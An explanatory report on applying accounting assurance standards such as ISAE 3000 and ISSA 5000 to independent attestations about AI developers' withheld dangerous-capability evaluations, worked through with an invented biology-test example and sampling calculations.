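# Limited and reasonable assurance in attestations about AI evaluations

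## Background: confidential review of withheld AI evaluation methods

An attestation about an AI evaluation is an independent reviewer's published conclusion on a claim that an AI developer has made about a test of its own model. Attestations are needed when a developer publishes a test result but withholds how it ran the test, so readers cannot check the result. A reviewer can examine the withheld material in confidence and publish a conclusion without revealing it. Accountants have long done this kind of work on company accounts, and they now do it on sustainability reports too. Their standards set out two strengths of conclusion, limited assurance and reasonable assurance.

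Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. How useful the auditors' conclusions are to others will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and how they word their findings.

### What developers test and what they publish

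A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. Dangerous capability evaluations test what the model can do, for instance whether it could give real help with making a biological weapon. Many leading companies have committed to running these evaluations regularly, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting them. A common form is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that a program grades. The research group Epoch AI found that benchmarks made up about 40% of the biological-risk evaluations in Anthropic's published reports, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. Developers also use red teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help out of the model, and uplift studies, which compare people working with the model to people working without it.

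Developers set thresholds because a score means little until somebody decides what score would be worrying. McCaslin and colleagues describe a "rule out" threshold, which relies on a test that is easier than the real-world task. A model that does badly on such a test probably lacks the ability to do the task. However, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. A model may score low because it is weak, because its safety training made it refuse to answer, or because the testers did too little elicitation (the prompting, tools and further training that bring out a model's full ability).

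Developers publish their results in model reports, which many call system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a recent and fairly informative example. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. In two of them, the model has to design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. The card briefly describes these two tests and gives the score above which Anthropic considers a result notable (0.80) and the scores the model reached (0.81 and 0.87). Anthropic refers readers to earlier cards for a fuller account. In another test, the model has to design DNA fragments that would evade screening at gene-synthesis companies. It met all five grading criteria for one of ten target pathogens. Readers of the card know only from Anthropic's own warning that the automatic grader for this test may reject some approaches that would work and pass some that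 would not.

McCaslin and colleagues found that evaluation reports frequently omit basic details of method, and that some developers alter a public benchmark without clearly explaining the changes. For tests other than benchmarks, Epoch AI judged the published information insufficient to show what the measured performance corresponds to. Sometimes a whole passage is missing, as in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader document on all the company's models and safeguards, whose table of contents lists an appendix marked only as redacted.

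### Why developers withhold the method

The first reason is that the material could help someone do harm. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen consists of detailed questions about making a pathogen, with reference answers. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which presents a biosecurity benchmark for AI agents, leaves out the prompt for its task on evading screening. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that the prompts and tools that draw out a model's dangerous abilities can themselves be hazardous. Researchers who publish a study of AI assistance in weapons development may also inadvertently violate national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

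The second reason is contamination. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, which can include published tests. A later model may then recall answers that it could not have worked out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that this can inflate apparent capability. In a test for dangerous capabilities, an inflated score errs on the side of caution, but the developer can no longer tell a dangerous model from one that has seen the answers, and can more easily dismiss a high score.

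The third reason for withholding evaluation methods is their commercial value. Test sets and graders cost money to build, and elicitation methods can reveal how a company gets the best out of its models. Anthropic (2025) explained that it redacted text from a pilot risk report if the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without a matching public benefit. Such limits can apply even to what governments receive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy on informing the authorities about a model that poses a serious risk. Under that policy, the developer may share details such as evaluation design, subject to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information".

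Of the three reasons, the commercial one is the weakest for the public because it mainly benefits the developer. The larger problem is that outsiders cannot distinguish any of the three from a bad reason, such as a poor method or an embarrassing result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential, but also observe that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. McCaslin and colleagues recall a precedent from the drug industry, where Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

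### An invented example

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model. It has built a biology test of 200 tasks and run the model on each task five times. The grader marked 310 of the 1,000 recorded runs as successes, so the score is 31%. The developer had set its danger threshold at 50%. It publishes the score, the threshold and a sentence or two on what the test covers, but withholds the tasks, prompts, grading rules and logs.

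From the published text, an outsider can confirm little more than that 31 is less than 50. They cannot tell whether the tasks resemble anything a weapon-maker would need to do, whether the model refused half of them, or whether there were other runs besides these 1,000.

### The reviewer and the other parties

When details of an evaluation are sensitive, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer omit them from the public report, show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement in the report. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors in many industries already examine non-public information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

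How much the reviewer sees can vary widely. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a range of disclosure to outside evaluators. At the low end, the company gives yes-or-no answers about its internal testing. At the next level, it describes its methodology, which helps outsiders interpret the results and spot limitations. At the high end, it provides full transcripts of the runs. Outsiders can use these to verify the reported results and find mistakes, but transcripts are also the most likely to contain hazardous information. In practice, a reviewer may get a mixture. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, it drew on five redacted passages and answers to more than two dozen questions.

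Cryptography might replace some of this work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which a company could use to show that a fixed private model had completed a specified evaluation with a stated result, without revealing the model's weights or training data. Such a proof would settle whether the 31% was the true output of the test, but not whether the test was any good.

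ISAE 3000, the accounting profession's international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information, fits this situation reasonably well. It uses the term "assurance engagement" for work in which an independent practitioner gathers evidence about someone else's claim and publishes a conclusion meant to raise readers' confidence in that claim. Brown (2026) argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that people working on AI audits keep trying to re-derive what this standard already contains. The standard's text, reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), distinguishes five roles.

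| Role | What it involves | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the thing under measurement | The developer, which built the model |
| Measurer or evaluator | Applies the criteria and produces the result | The developer's test team, which made the 1,000 runs and computed the 31% |
| Engaging party | Agrees the terms of the work with the practitioner | The developer, which hires the reviewer |
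| Practitioner | Gathers evidence and reports a conclusion | The outside reviewer |
| Intended users | Make decisions on the strength of the result | Customers, regulators, researchers and members of the public |

The developer holds three of the five roles, which ISAE 3000 allows and which is common in other fields. The practitioner cannot be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. The developer may be an intended user but not the only one, so a private memo to its managers would ordinarily fall outside the definition. The reviewer does not have to be an accountant. A technical group can work under the standard if it meets ethics and quality control requirements at least as demanding as those for accountants.

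Other parties could fill some of these roles. If a contractor built and ran the biology test, it would be the measurer. A regulator, or a body within the company but separate from management, might commission the review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so. The choice of engaging party matters because that party negotiates the terms. Under ISAE 3000 the practitioner decides which procedures to carry out, but Brundage and colleagues note that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of reviews that involve non-public information.

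A developer that hires a reviewer is still responsible for getting its result right. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text makes the measurer responsible for having a reasonable basis for its result, and a practitioner's report does not replace the measurer's own checks.

### Claim, criteria, evidence and conclusion

The claim in the example is that the model scored 31% on the developer's biology test, below the danger threshold of 50%. ISAE 3000 calls this the subject matter information, meaning the outcome of measuring something (here, the model's performance on biology tasks) against criteria. The exact wording matters because a reviewer could check the test score flawlessly and still have no grounds for concluding whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

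Criteria are what the measurement is made against. The standard calls them "benchmarks", in the everyday sense and not the AI one. In the example they include the rules for what counts as a success, the method for turning 1,000 marks into one percentage, and the threshold. Suitable criteria have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A grading rule that failed every correct answer in an unexpected format would not be neutral, because it would lower the score in the developer's favour. Brown says that nobody can audit the claim "the system is fair" until someone specifies a measure and a tolerance. He adds that most criteria in AI are made for the occasion, whereas recognised bodies issue the criteria for financial accounts. So the reviewer has to judge whether the criteria themselves, which in the example the developer made, are sound.

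Evidence is the information the reviewer uses to reach a conclusion. The reviewer of the biology test might recount the successes from the logs, read a sample of answers against the grading rules, rerun some tasks and question the staff. ISAE 3000 calls the quantity of evidence its sufficiency and the quality its appropriateness. A thousand complete logs give the reviewer plenty of evidence about those thousand runs, but none about an earlier batch that the developer deleted.

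The conclusion is the reviewer's written answer to whether the claim is free from material misstatement, meaning an error or omission large enough to change a reader's decision. Reporting 310 successes when a recount finds 312 would not be material, because no reader would decide differently. If the model had refused to answer in most of the 690 failed runs, leaving that out would be material, because knowing it would change many readers' decisions.

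### Attesting to an evaluation and running one

Under ISAE 3000, an engagement is direct if the practitioner does the measuring and an attestation engagement if someone else does. A reviewer who examines the developer's 1,000 runs is performing an attestation engagement. An outside laboratory that obtains access to the model, gives it the laboratory's own biology test and publishes the score is running an evaluation, which would count as a direct engagement if the laboratory followed the standard. The developer cannot turn this into an attestation engagement by adopting the laboratory's score as its own, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text expressly rules out. A reviewer who reruns 20 of the developer's 200 tasks to check whether the logs are accurate is still performing an attestation engagement, because repeating a procedure is an ordinary way to gather evidence.

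If the developer's decision to release the model rests on the published 31%, somebody has to check that number. An outsider's own test would not show whether it is correct, and would have to solve the problems of hazard and contamination again. The case for such a test is that an attestation inherits the developer's choice of tasks and threshold. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own metrics and criteria instead of only validating the ones a company has picked.

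### Two levels of assurance

In either kind of engagement, the reviewer can aim for one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for example that the developer has fairly stated the 31% score. For limited assurance, the reviewer does less work and reports whether anything has come to their attention that suggests the claim is materially wrong. Which level can a reviewer honestly give after seeing a withheld AI evaluation in confidence, and what will readers take it to mean?

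## How the standards define the two levels

ISAE 3000 separates the two levels by engagement risk, the chance that the reviewer gives a clean conclusion when the claim is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer reduces this risk to "an acceptably low level". For limited assurance, the reviewer accepts a greater risk, but the assurance must still be "meaningful", according to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text of the standard.

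Neither definition includes a number, so reviewers judge the risk instead of calculating it. They can break it into three parts. The claim may be prone to error (inherent risk), the developer's own checks may fail to catch an error (control risk), and the reviewer's procedures may miss it too (detection risk). Suppose the automatic grader in the biology test fails some correct answers. Nobody at the developer compares its marks with an expert's, and the reviewer happens to sample only runs that were marked correctly. The reviewer then signs a clean conclusion on a score that is too low. A larger sample might have prevented this, but the reviewer cannot directly influence the grader or the developer's checks.

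Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty. Reviewers test samples, controls have limits, and much of the available evidence is persuasive without being conclusive.

The level of assurance changes how much work the reviewer does, but not the requirements the claim must meet. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains that reviewers apply the same materiality at both levels. If leaving out the model's refusals would be a material omission under reasonable assurance, it is one under limited assurance too. Criteria that are unsuitable at one level are also unsuitable at the other, so a developer cannot make a badly designed grading rule acceptable by asking for limited assurance.

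### An engagement step by step

Before accepting the work at either level, the reviewer must establish that the criteria are suitable and available to readers, and that the reviewer is likely to be able to obtain the necessary evidence. If the developer's terms are so restrictive that the reviewer expects to be unable to reach a conclusion, the reviewer must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless a law requires it.

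Where the two levels call for different work, ISAE 3000 sets out the requirements in two columns and marks each paragraph L or R.

| Step | Limited assurance (L) | Reasonable assurance (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the subject (paragraphs 46 and 47) | Learn enough to identify areas where a material misstatement is likely, and consider the process that produced the claim | Learn enough to identify and assess the risks, evaluate the design of relevant controls and confirm that they exist |
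| Choosing procedures (48) | Address the likely problem areas | Respond to the assessed risks, and in some cases test whether controls work |
| Reacting to surprises (49) | Investigate anything that suggests a material misstatement | Revise the risk assessment and change the planned procedures |
| Wording the conclusion (69) | State whether anything has come to the reviewer's attention | Give a positive opinion |

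In the biology test, a reviewer aiming for limited assurance might ask the test team how each run gets its mark and how the 1,000 marks produce the 31% result. From the answers, the reviewer should be able to list where errors could arise, such as in the grader or the treatment of refusals. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer also has to examine the developer's controls over the process, and asking the staff about them is not enough. If the developer says that a second person approves every change to the grading rules, the reviewer might inspect the approvals. At both levels, the reviewer must ask whether anyone knows of an actual, suspected or alleged intentional misstatement.

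The reviewer then chooses from the same procedures at either level: inspecting documents, observing work, getting confirmation from others, recalculating, repeating a procedure, analysing the figures for odd patterns, and asking questions. A limited-assurance reviewer may rely more on questions and analysis, pick fewer items and use more aggregated data. They might compare the 31% with the score of the developer's previous model, ask about any surprising gap and weigh the answer against what they already know. For reasonable assurance, an analysis has to be precise enough to reveal a material error. The reviewer might work out an expected success rate for each group of tasks and examine the runs where the reported rate differs.

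If a reviewer aiming for reasonable assurance plans to rely on controls, or cannot get enough evidence from other procedures, they must also test whether the controls work. The second condition could easily apply in the biology example, because the 1,000 logs provide no evidence about runs the team discarded. The reviewer would probably have to test the system that is supposed to record every run.

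The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes ISAE 3000, decided that evidence, rather than a fixed list of procedures, should define limited assurance. According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2013), a staff paper on revising the standard, a few commenters on the draft wanted procedures to define the level, but the board thought that questions and analysis would not be appropriate for every subject.

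ICAEW's comparison of two kinds of limited assurance supports that decision. When an auditor reviews a listed company's half-year accounts, questions and analysis are ordinarily enough, because the auditor has audited the company before, knows its controls and can rely on the cross-checks built into double-entry bookkeeping. A company's carbon footprint may come from one employee's spreadsheet, with no established trends to compare it with, so the same procedures can give much less assurance. An AI evaluation is closer to the carbon footprint. The developer designed the test, there may be only a few earlier scores, and there are no double-entry cross-checks. A reviewer who only asked questions and compared totals would learn little about the 31%.

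### When a limited-assurance reviewer notices a problem

In a limited assurance engagement, a reviewer who finds signs that the claim may be materially wrong must investigate further. Suppose the reviewer reads a few of the 690 failed runs and finds that the model refused to answer in most of them. Even though the engagement calls for only a small sample, the reviewer must keep investigating until they can conclude that the refusals probably do not make the claim materially wrong, or establish that they do. They may ask the developer to look into the refusals and correct the published claim. If they cannot settle the question either way, they have a scope limitation, meaning that they could not get evidence they needed.

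The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text gives examples of when this extra work is needed. A possible error of 100 units generally would not require it if the threshold for a material error is 10,000 units. But if the criteria permit an error rate of 10% and the reviewer finds 9% in a test, the reviewer may need to do more, because the true rate could well be over the limit.

Some commenters on the draft of ISAE 3000 worried that the rule would force reviewers to investigate remote possibilities, since it applies as soon as a claim "may be" materially wrong. The IAASB kept the wording, explaining that the duty arises only when the reviewer becomes aware of a particular matter, not a general risk known at the planning stage.

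Because of this duty, a conclusion that "nothing has come to our attention" means that the reviewer either found no sign of a material problem or followed up the signs they did find. Its reliability still depends on how much the reviewer examined, because a reviewer who opens three logs is unlikely to notice anything worth following up.

### Weighing the evidence

At the end of the work, the reviewer has to consider all the relevant evidence, including whatever contradicts the claim. They keep a list of errors the developer has not corrected, except clearly trivial ones, and decide whether these are material individually or together. Two miscounted successes would not be material by themselves, but a dozen small mistakes that all lower the score might be.

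As a rule, the reviewer can trust what they observe directly more than what somebody tells them, and a record made at the time more than a later recollection. The developer must also sign a letter confirming that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. The letter can't replace other evidence that the reviewer could reasonably expect to get. If the developer refuses to sign, the refusal counts as evidence.

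A reviewer who fails to get enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not change the engagement to limited assurance for that reason. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text explicitly prohibits this, though it allows a change of level for other reasons, such as a change in what the readers need. If the developer agrees to a reasonable assurance engagement and then refuses to provide the logs, the reviewer must look for other evidence. If there isn't enough, the reviewer must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw.

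If the developer instead announces before the work begins that nobody outside will see the logs, the reviewer may accept a limited assurance engagement, provided they still expect enough evidence for a meaningful result. A developer can therefore influence the level of assurance by restricting access early, and the main protection against abuse is the reviewer's judgment of what counts as meaningful.

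### The floor under limited assurance

Limited assurance covers a range of levels. The lowest is likely to raise readers' confidence in the claim to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential", and the highest is just below reasonable assurance. Two reviewers could therefore both give limited assurance on the 31% after doing very different amounts of work. One might have interviewed the test team and recalculated the percentage, while the other might also have read 100 runs and had an independent biologist regrade them.

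The reviewer decides where in the range an engagement should fall. ISAE 3000 lists factors to consider, including the subject, the criteria, accepted practice for similar work and the readers' needs. Readers may also expect a quick and cheap conclusion. Accepted practice helps little with AI evaluations because there isn't much of it yet.

The most relevant factor is how a wrong conclusion would affect readers. The worse the consequences, the more assurance is needed for it to be meaningful, and in some cases only reasonable assurance is enough. A developer that wrongly concludes that its model is below a danger threshold for biology may release a model that helps someone make a pathogen. On a natural reading, such claims therefore need well above the minimum level of limited assurance, and perhaps reasonable assurance. But a reviewer has to make that judgement for each engagement, and can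 cite the developer's budget and timetable as reasons to accept less.

### How reviewers word a clean conclusion

Accountants call a clean conclusion "unmodified". For the invented developer, a reasonable assurance conclusion could read:

> In our opinion, the developer's statement that its model scored 31% on the biology test is, in all material respects, fairly stated.

For limited assurance, it could read:

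> Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer's statement that its model scored 31% on the biology test is not fairly stated, in all material respects.

The second version is harder to read, mostly because of the double negative. ISAE 3000 sets only the form of the conclusion at each level, not its exact words, because the IAASB wanted reviewers to be able to adapt the wording to many different subjects. The form is positive for reasonable assurance and "whether anything has come to our attention" for limited assurance. The conclusion may also be about the subject itself, for example whether the developer followed its own protocol when running the test.

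Besides the conclusion, the report must include the level of assurance, the criteria, any significant inherent limitations of the measurement, and a summary of the work. A limited assurance report must also include a warning that the procedures were less extensive than for reasonable assurance and that the resulting assurance is "substantially lower". Its summary is usually more detailed, because "limited assurance" covers a range of work and readers cannot tell from the term alone where in that range the work fell. The reviewer may also list procedures they skipped but would have carried out for reasonable assurance.

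A limited assurance report therefore tends to describe the work at greater length, even though its conclusion is weaker. Some commenters on the draft feared this would make limited assurance look like the stronger level. The IAASB thought the "substantially lower" warning would reduce that risk.

Under the standards, a reviewer can also split a claim into parts and give a separate conclusion on each, at different levels. For instance, they could give reasonable assurance that the developer counted the successes correctly, and limited assurance on how it graded them. A reviewer may not report with a symbol alone. If the developer puts a badge on its model page, the full written report has to be readily available alongside it, perhaps through a link.

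### Qualified and adverse conclusions and disclaimers

A reviewer who finds a material problem, or cannot get evidence that could be material, has to modify the conclusion. The type of modification depends on the kind of problem and on whether it is pervasive. A problem is pervasive if it is not confined to particular parts of the claim, affects a substantial proportion of it, or is fundamental to the reader's understanding.

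| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is wrong | Qualified conclusion | Adverse conclusion |
| The reviewer could not get enough evidence | Qualified conclusion | Disclaimer of conclusion |

A qualified conclusion is clean "except for" a stated matter. If the developer had lost the logs for one small group of tasks, the reviewer might qualify the conclusion for that group and otherwise accept the score. An adverse conclusion means the claim is wrong as a whole. It would be right if the reviewer discovered that the developer had left out a batch of runs in which the model scored above 50%. In a disclaimer, the reviewer declines to give a conclusion, for example because the developer would not show them the grading rules or any of the logs.

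Adverse conclusions are worded the same way at both levels. A limited-assurance reviewer who discovers the hidden batch writes that the developer's statement does not present the result fairly, not that something has come to their attention. Reviewers use the cautious negative form when they have found nothing seriously wrong.

A reviewer who cannot carry out one particular procedure does not have to modify the conclusion. If the developer will not let the reviewer rerun any tasks on the model, the reviewer may get enough evidence from the original logs and the records of the system that ran the tasks. A lack of sufficient evidence can require a modified conclusion, whether it results from a refusal by the developer, an accidental deletion, or the reviewer arriving too late to watch the test.

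Reviewers may also make recommendations or draw attention to something important that the developer has disclosed, without changing their conclusion. They must keep these comments separate from the conclusion, because otherwise a reader might not know whether a criticism was a qualification or only advice.

### Agreed-upon procedures and the American terms

Some outside checks produce no assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the practitioner agree on a list of procedures, and the practitioner carries them out and reports the findings. The international standard for these engagements is ISRS 4400. For the biology test, the practitioner might report counting 1,000 logs, finding 310 marked as successes and calculating a success rate of 31%, but would give no conclusion on whether the developer's claim was right.

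Such a report can be useful because it is specific and hard to misquote, but readers have to decide for themselves whether the procedures were the right ones. In an assurance engagement, the practitioner is responsible for choosing the procedures and may have to add more when something unexpected turns up. By contrast, someone who has agreed only to count successes can report an accurate count of 310 without looking at the refusals. Consulting work also falls outside ISAE 3000, since the consultant typically writes for the client's own use.

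American accountants use different names for the two levels. Under the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), an "examination" leads to an opinion and corresponds to reasonable assurance. A "review" corresponds to limited assurance, and the practitioner reports whether they are aware of any material changes the claim needs. This term can cause confusion in AI, where people use "review" for almost any outside reading of a document. The AICPA also has its own standard for agreed-upon procedures.

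### Why there are two levels

Accountants already used the negative form in reviews of company accounts when the IAASB approved an earlier version of ISAE 3000 in 2003. The board consulted on three drafts before settling the definitions of the two levels. It began to revise the standard in 2009, published a new draft in 2011, and received 57 comment letters on it.

Most commenters supported the two definitions but generally wanted a clearer distinction between them. Some complained that the difference between "acceptably low" risk and risk that is "acceptable in the circumstances" was too subtle. The complaint is fair, since the two phrases mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English, and only the added statement that the risk is greater for limited assurance distinguishes them.

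The IAASB considered and rejected clearer labels for the two levels. It thought "positive assurance" and "negative assurance" tended to make the lower level sound weaker than it was. It rejected "high" and "moderate" because neither the board nor practitioners could say precisely how much assurance those words meant across so many subjects. The board preferred to rely on the summary of work to show what the reviewer had done. It also added guidance on how the procedures differ and defined "meaningful" as clearly more than inconsequential.

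The IAASB mostly relied on the earlier debate to justify having two levels. It considered the matter settled in 2003 and did not reopen it. The *Basis for Conclusions* therefore gives a better explanation of why the board kept two levels than of why two is the right number. A lower level is attractive in practice because it costs less, and cost has since been decisive in European law on sustainability reports.

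### Sustainability reports and ISSA 5000

Sustainability reports cover matters such as a company's greenhouse gas emissions and, like AI evaluations, often rely on new measurements and uncertain estimates. For years, practitioners reviewed them under ISAE 3000, but the IAASB has now written a separate standard, ISSA 5000. It approved the standard in September 2024 and issued it that November (IAASB, *Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025). ISSA 5000 takes effect for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so if a company's financial year is the calendar year, the standard will first apply to its report for 2027.

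Each country decides whether to adopt ISSA 5000. In September 2026, the IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* listed 24 jurisdictions that had adopted it or a local equivalent, including the United Kingdom, Brazil and South Africa. Australia's version applies to periods that began on or after 1 January 2025. In the United States, the AICPA is working to align its attestation standards with ISSA 5000.

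ISSA 5000 keeps both levels but requires somewhat more at the lower one. Under ISAE 3000, a limited-assurance reviewer only has to identify areas where a misstatement is likely. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025), the new standard requires a risk assessment at both levels, but in different detail. For limited assurance, the reviewer assesses risk for each disclosure (each piece of reported information). For reasonable assurance, the reviewer assesses risk for the assertions within a disclosure, such as that it is complete or accurate. If the 31% score were a disclosure, a limited-assurance reviewer would consider how likely it was to be wrong. A reasonable-assurance reviewer would separately consider whether the developer had included all the runs, graded them properly and added them up correctly.

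The two levels share most of their requirements. The IAASB counts 38 pages of requirements for limited assurance and 39 for reasonable assurance.

The wording of conclusions has barely changed. In a sample limited assurance report from the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), the practitioner writes that nothing has come to their attention that makes them believe the sustainability report "is not fairly presented, in all material respects". This conclusion comes at the start, and the "substantially lower" warning follows almost immediately. In a later section, the practitioner describes inherent limitations, including large uncertainties in estimates of emissions from the company's suppliers and customers. A reviewer of the biology test could use such a section to explain that the score depends on how well the developer elicited the model's abilities.

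An AI evaluation is not normally sustainability information, so a reviewer of the biology test would still work under ISAE 3000. But the newer reports are a good source of wording.

### The EU's change of plan

The European Union makes large companies obtain assurance on their sustainability reports, and it originally intended to raise the required level over time. Compliance & Risks' *EU Omnibus I Finalized* compares the original plan with the new one. Under the original plan, the European Commission was to adopt standards for limited assurance by 1 October 2026 and standards for reasonable assurance by 1 October 2028, the latter after an assessment of whether that was feasible.

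The EU has since dropped the second part of the plan. In 2025 the Commission proposed a package of simplifications, the "Omnibus", which became Directive (EU) 2026/470. The European Parliament approved the text in December 2025 and the Council of the European Union on 24 February 2026, according to BDO's *Final Omnibus changes published in the EU Official Journal* (2026). The directive came into force on 18 March 2026, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to write it into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. It also narrows the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and an annual turnover above €450 million.

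Limited assurance remains compulsory for these companies. The Commission now has until 1 July 2027 to adopt a standard for it, which it is basing on ISSA 5000. The only reason the directive's preamble on EUR-Lex gives for removing the reasonable assurance standards is to avoid raising companies' assurance costs. Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026) adds that companies may leave commercially sensitive or classified information out of their reports under certain conditions, so European reviewers of sustainability reports will also have to handle withheld material.

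Before this change, in January 2025, the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) said that most jurisdictions that required assurance, or were moving towards requiring it, were starting with limited assurance and planned to move to reasonable assurance later. It also warned that some investors might want reasonable assurance anyway, because they were used to audited accounts. EU law is now due to require only limited assurance.

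## How much evidence each level takes

Limited assurance costs less because the reviewer gathers less evidence. Auditors use a simple model to work out how much evidence they need, and a sampling formula to convert part of the result into a number of items to check. Both can be applied to the biology test, but neither addresses the question that matters most to many readers.

ISAE 3000 sets no percentages for either level of assurance and says the level is "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification". ISCA's *Summary of Conforming Amendments SSA 315 (Revised 2021)*, which covers Singapore's auditing standards, says auditors of company accounts may express risks in percentages or in words. All the risk percentages below are illustrations, including the 5% used for reasonable assurance and the 30% for limited assurance.

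### The audit risk model

The model multiplies the three parts of engagement risk:

> risk of a wrong clean conclusion = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk, the chance of a material error before any checks, is fairly high for a new test in which a program grades long written answers. For example, a tool crash may count as a failure by the model. Such errors are less likely in a multiple-choice test.

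Control risk is the chance that a developer's own checks miss an error. The developer lowers it by having a biologist regrade some of the answers, or by using a system that automatically records every run. If the developer does neither, the reviewer should assume that any error is still in the results.

Detection risk is the chance that the reviewer also misses the error. It depends on how many transcripts (complete logs of single runs) the reviewer reads and on whether they know enough biology to recognise a good answer.

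Suppose the reviewer puts inherent risk at 40% and control risk at 50%. The claim then has a 20% chance of being materially wrong when it reaches the reviewer. The overall risk is 1% if the reviewer would miss such an error 5% of the time, 8% if they would miss it 40% of the time, and 18% if they would miss it 90% of the time.

Reviewers directly influence only detection risk, so they can start with the overall risk they want and use the model to calculate how much detection risk to accept. To keep the overall risk to 5% in this example, the reviewer can accept a 25% chance of missing a material error. If the developer had no checks at all, the acceptable chance would fall to 12.5%, and the reviewer would have to do more work.

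The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of American listed companies, splits detection risk into two parts, one for analysing the figures and one for testing individual items. In its illustration, an auditor who wants an overall risk of 5% and relies on nothing else can accept only a 5% risk in the item tests. If the company's controls would miss half of all material errors and the analysis would miss 30% of those, the auditor can accept a 33% risk in the item tests. The AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (1992) describes an invented auditor who accepts a 30% risk in a test of inventory prices because the controls are moderately effective and she plans other tests too. A 30% risk in one test can therefore be part of a reasonable assurance engagement.

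The PCAOB cautions that the model does not include every factor. Its results also depend on the accuracy of its inputs. An auditor who returns to the same company every year can judge inherent and control risk from experience, but the reviewer of a new biology test has little experience and may have to assume that both risks are at their maximum.

### How many transcripts to read

Suppose the reviewer plans to read a random sample of transcripts and regrade them. If a fraction *e* of all runs is misgraded, each transcript has a chance of 1 − *e* of being correctly graded, and a sample of *n* transcripts has a chance of (1 − *e*)ⁿ of containing no errors. The reviewer wants this chance to be no greater than some chosen risk, which gives the sample size:

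> n = ln(risk) / ln(1 − error rate)

The result, rounded up, is the number of transcripts the reviewer must read without finding a single error.

| Error to rule out | Transcripts at 5% risk | Transcripts at 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of runs misgraded (50 of 1,000) | 59 | 24 |
| 19% of runs misgraded (190 of 1,000) | 15 | 6 |

If 5% or more of the runs were misgraded, there would be at most a 5% chance of finding no errors in a sample of 59. This does not mean that a clean sample makes it 95% likely that the grading is sound, because that probability also depends on how likely the grading was to be sound before the sample was checked.

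At 5% risk, the AICPA's tables likewise give 59 items for a 5% error rate and 14 for a 20% error rate. The PCAOB gives an example of 60 items with no errors. The US housing department's audit guide (HUD, 2011) allows auditors to treat 90%, 95% or 99% confidence as a high degree of assurance, and calculates samples of 48 or 23 items at 90%. A US fuel regulation reproduced by J. J. Keller set the sample at 29 items for all but small populations, which matches 95% confidence and a 10% error rate. These numbers are conventions, and reviewers of AI evaluations have not yet agreed on their own.

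The second row of the table covers the published result. The model needed 500 successes to reach the 50% threshold, 190 more than the developer reported. For misgrading alone to have hidden that the model reached the threshold, the grader would have to have marked 190 passes as failures, which is 28% of the 690 failed runs. An error that large is easy to find. A reviewer who samples only from the failed runs needs 10 transcripts at 5% risk and 4 at 30%.

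Election auditors think in a similar way, since they mainly want to know whether the right candidate won. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) describes a method in which they keep examining ballots until the probability that the reported outcome is wrong falls below a limit, and gives 5% as a reasonable limit. If the probability never falls that low, they examine every ballot.

A reviewer who finds errors can still reach a conclusion, but needs a larger sample. By the AICPA's tables, one error in 60 items means the true error rate could be as high as 7.7%, at 5% risk. With six errors in 60, it could be as high as 18.8%, which just rules out the 19% that would reverse the biology result. However, the reviewer's best estimate would then be that 10% of all runs were misgraded. If these were all passes marked as failures, the true score would be about 41%, which many readers would want to know.

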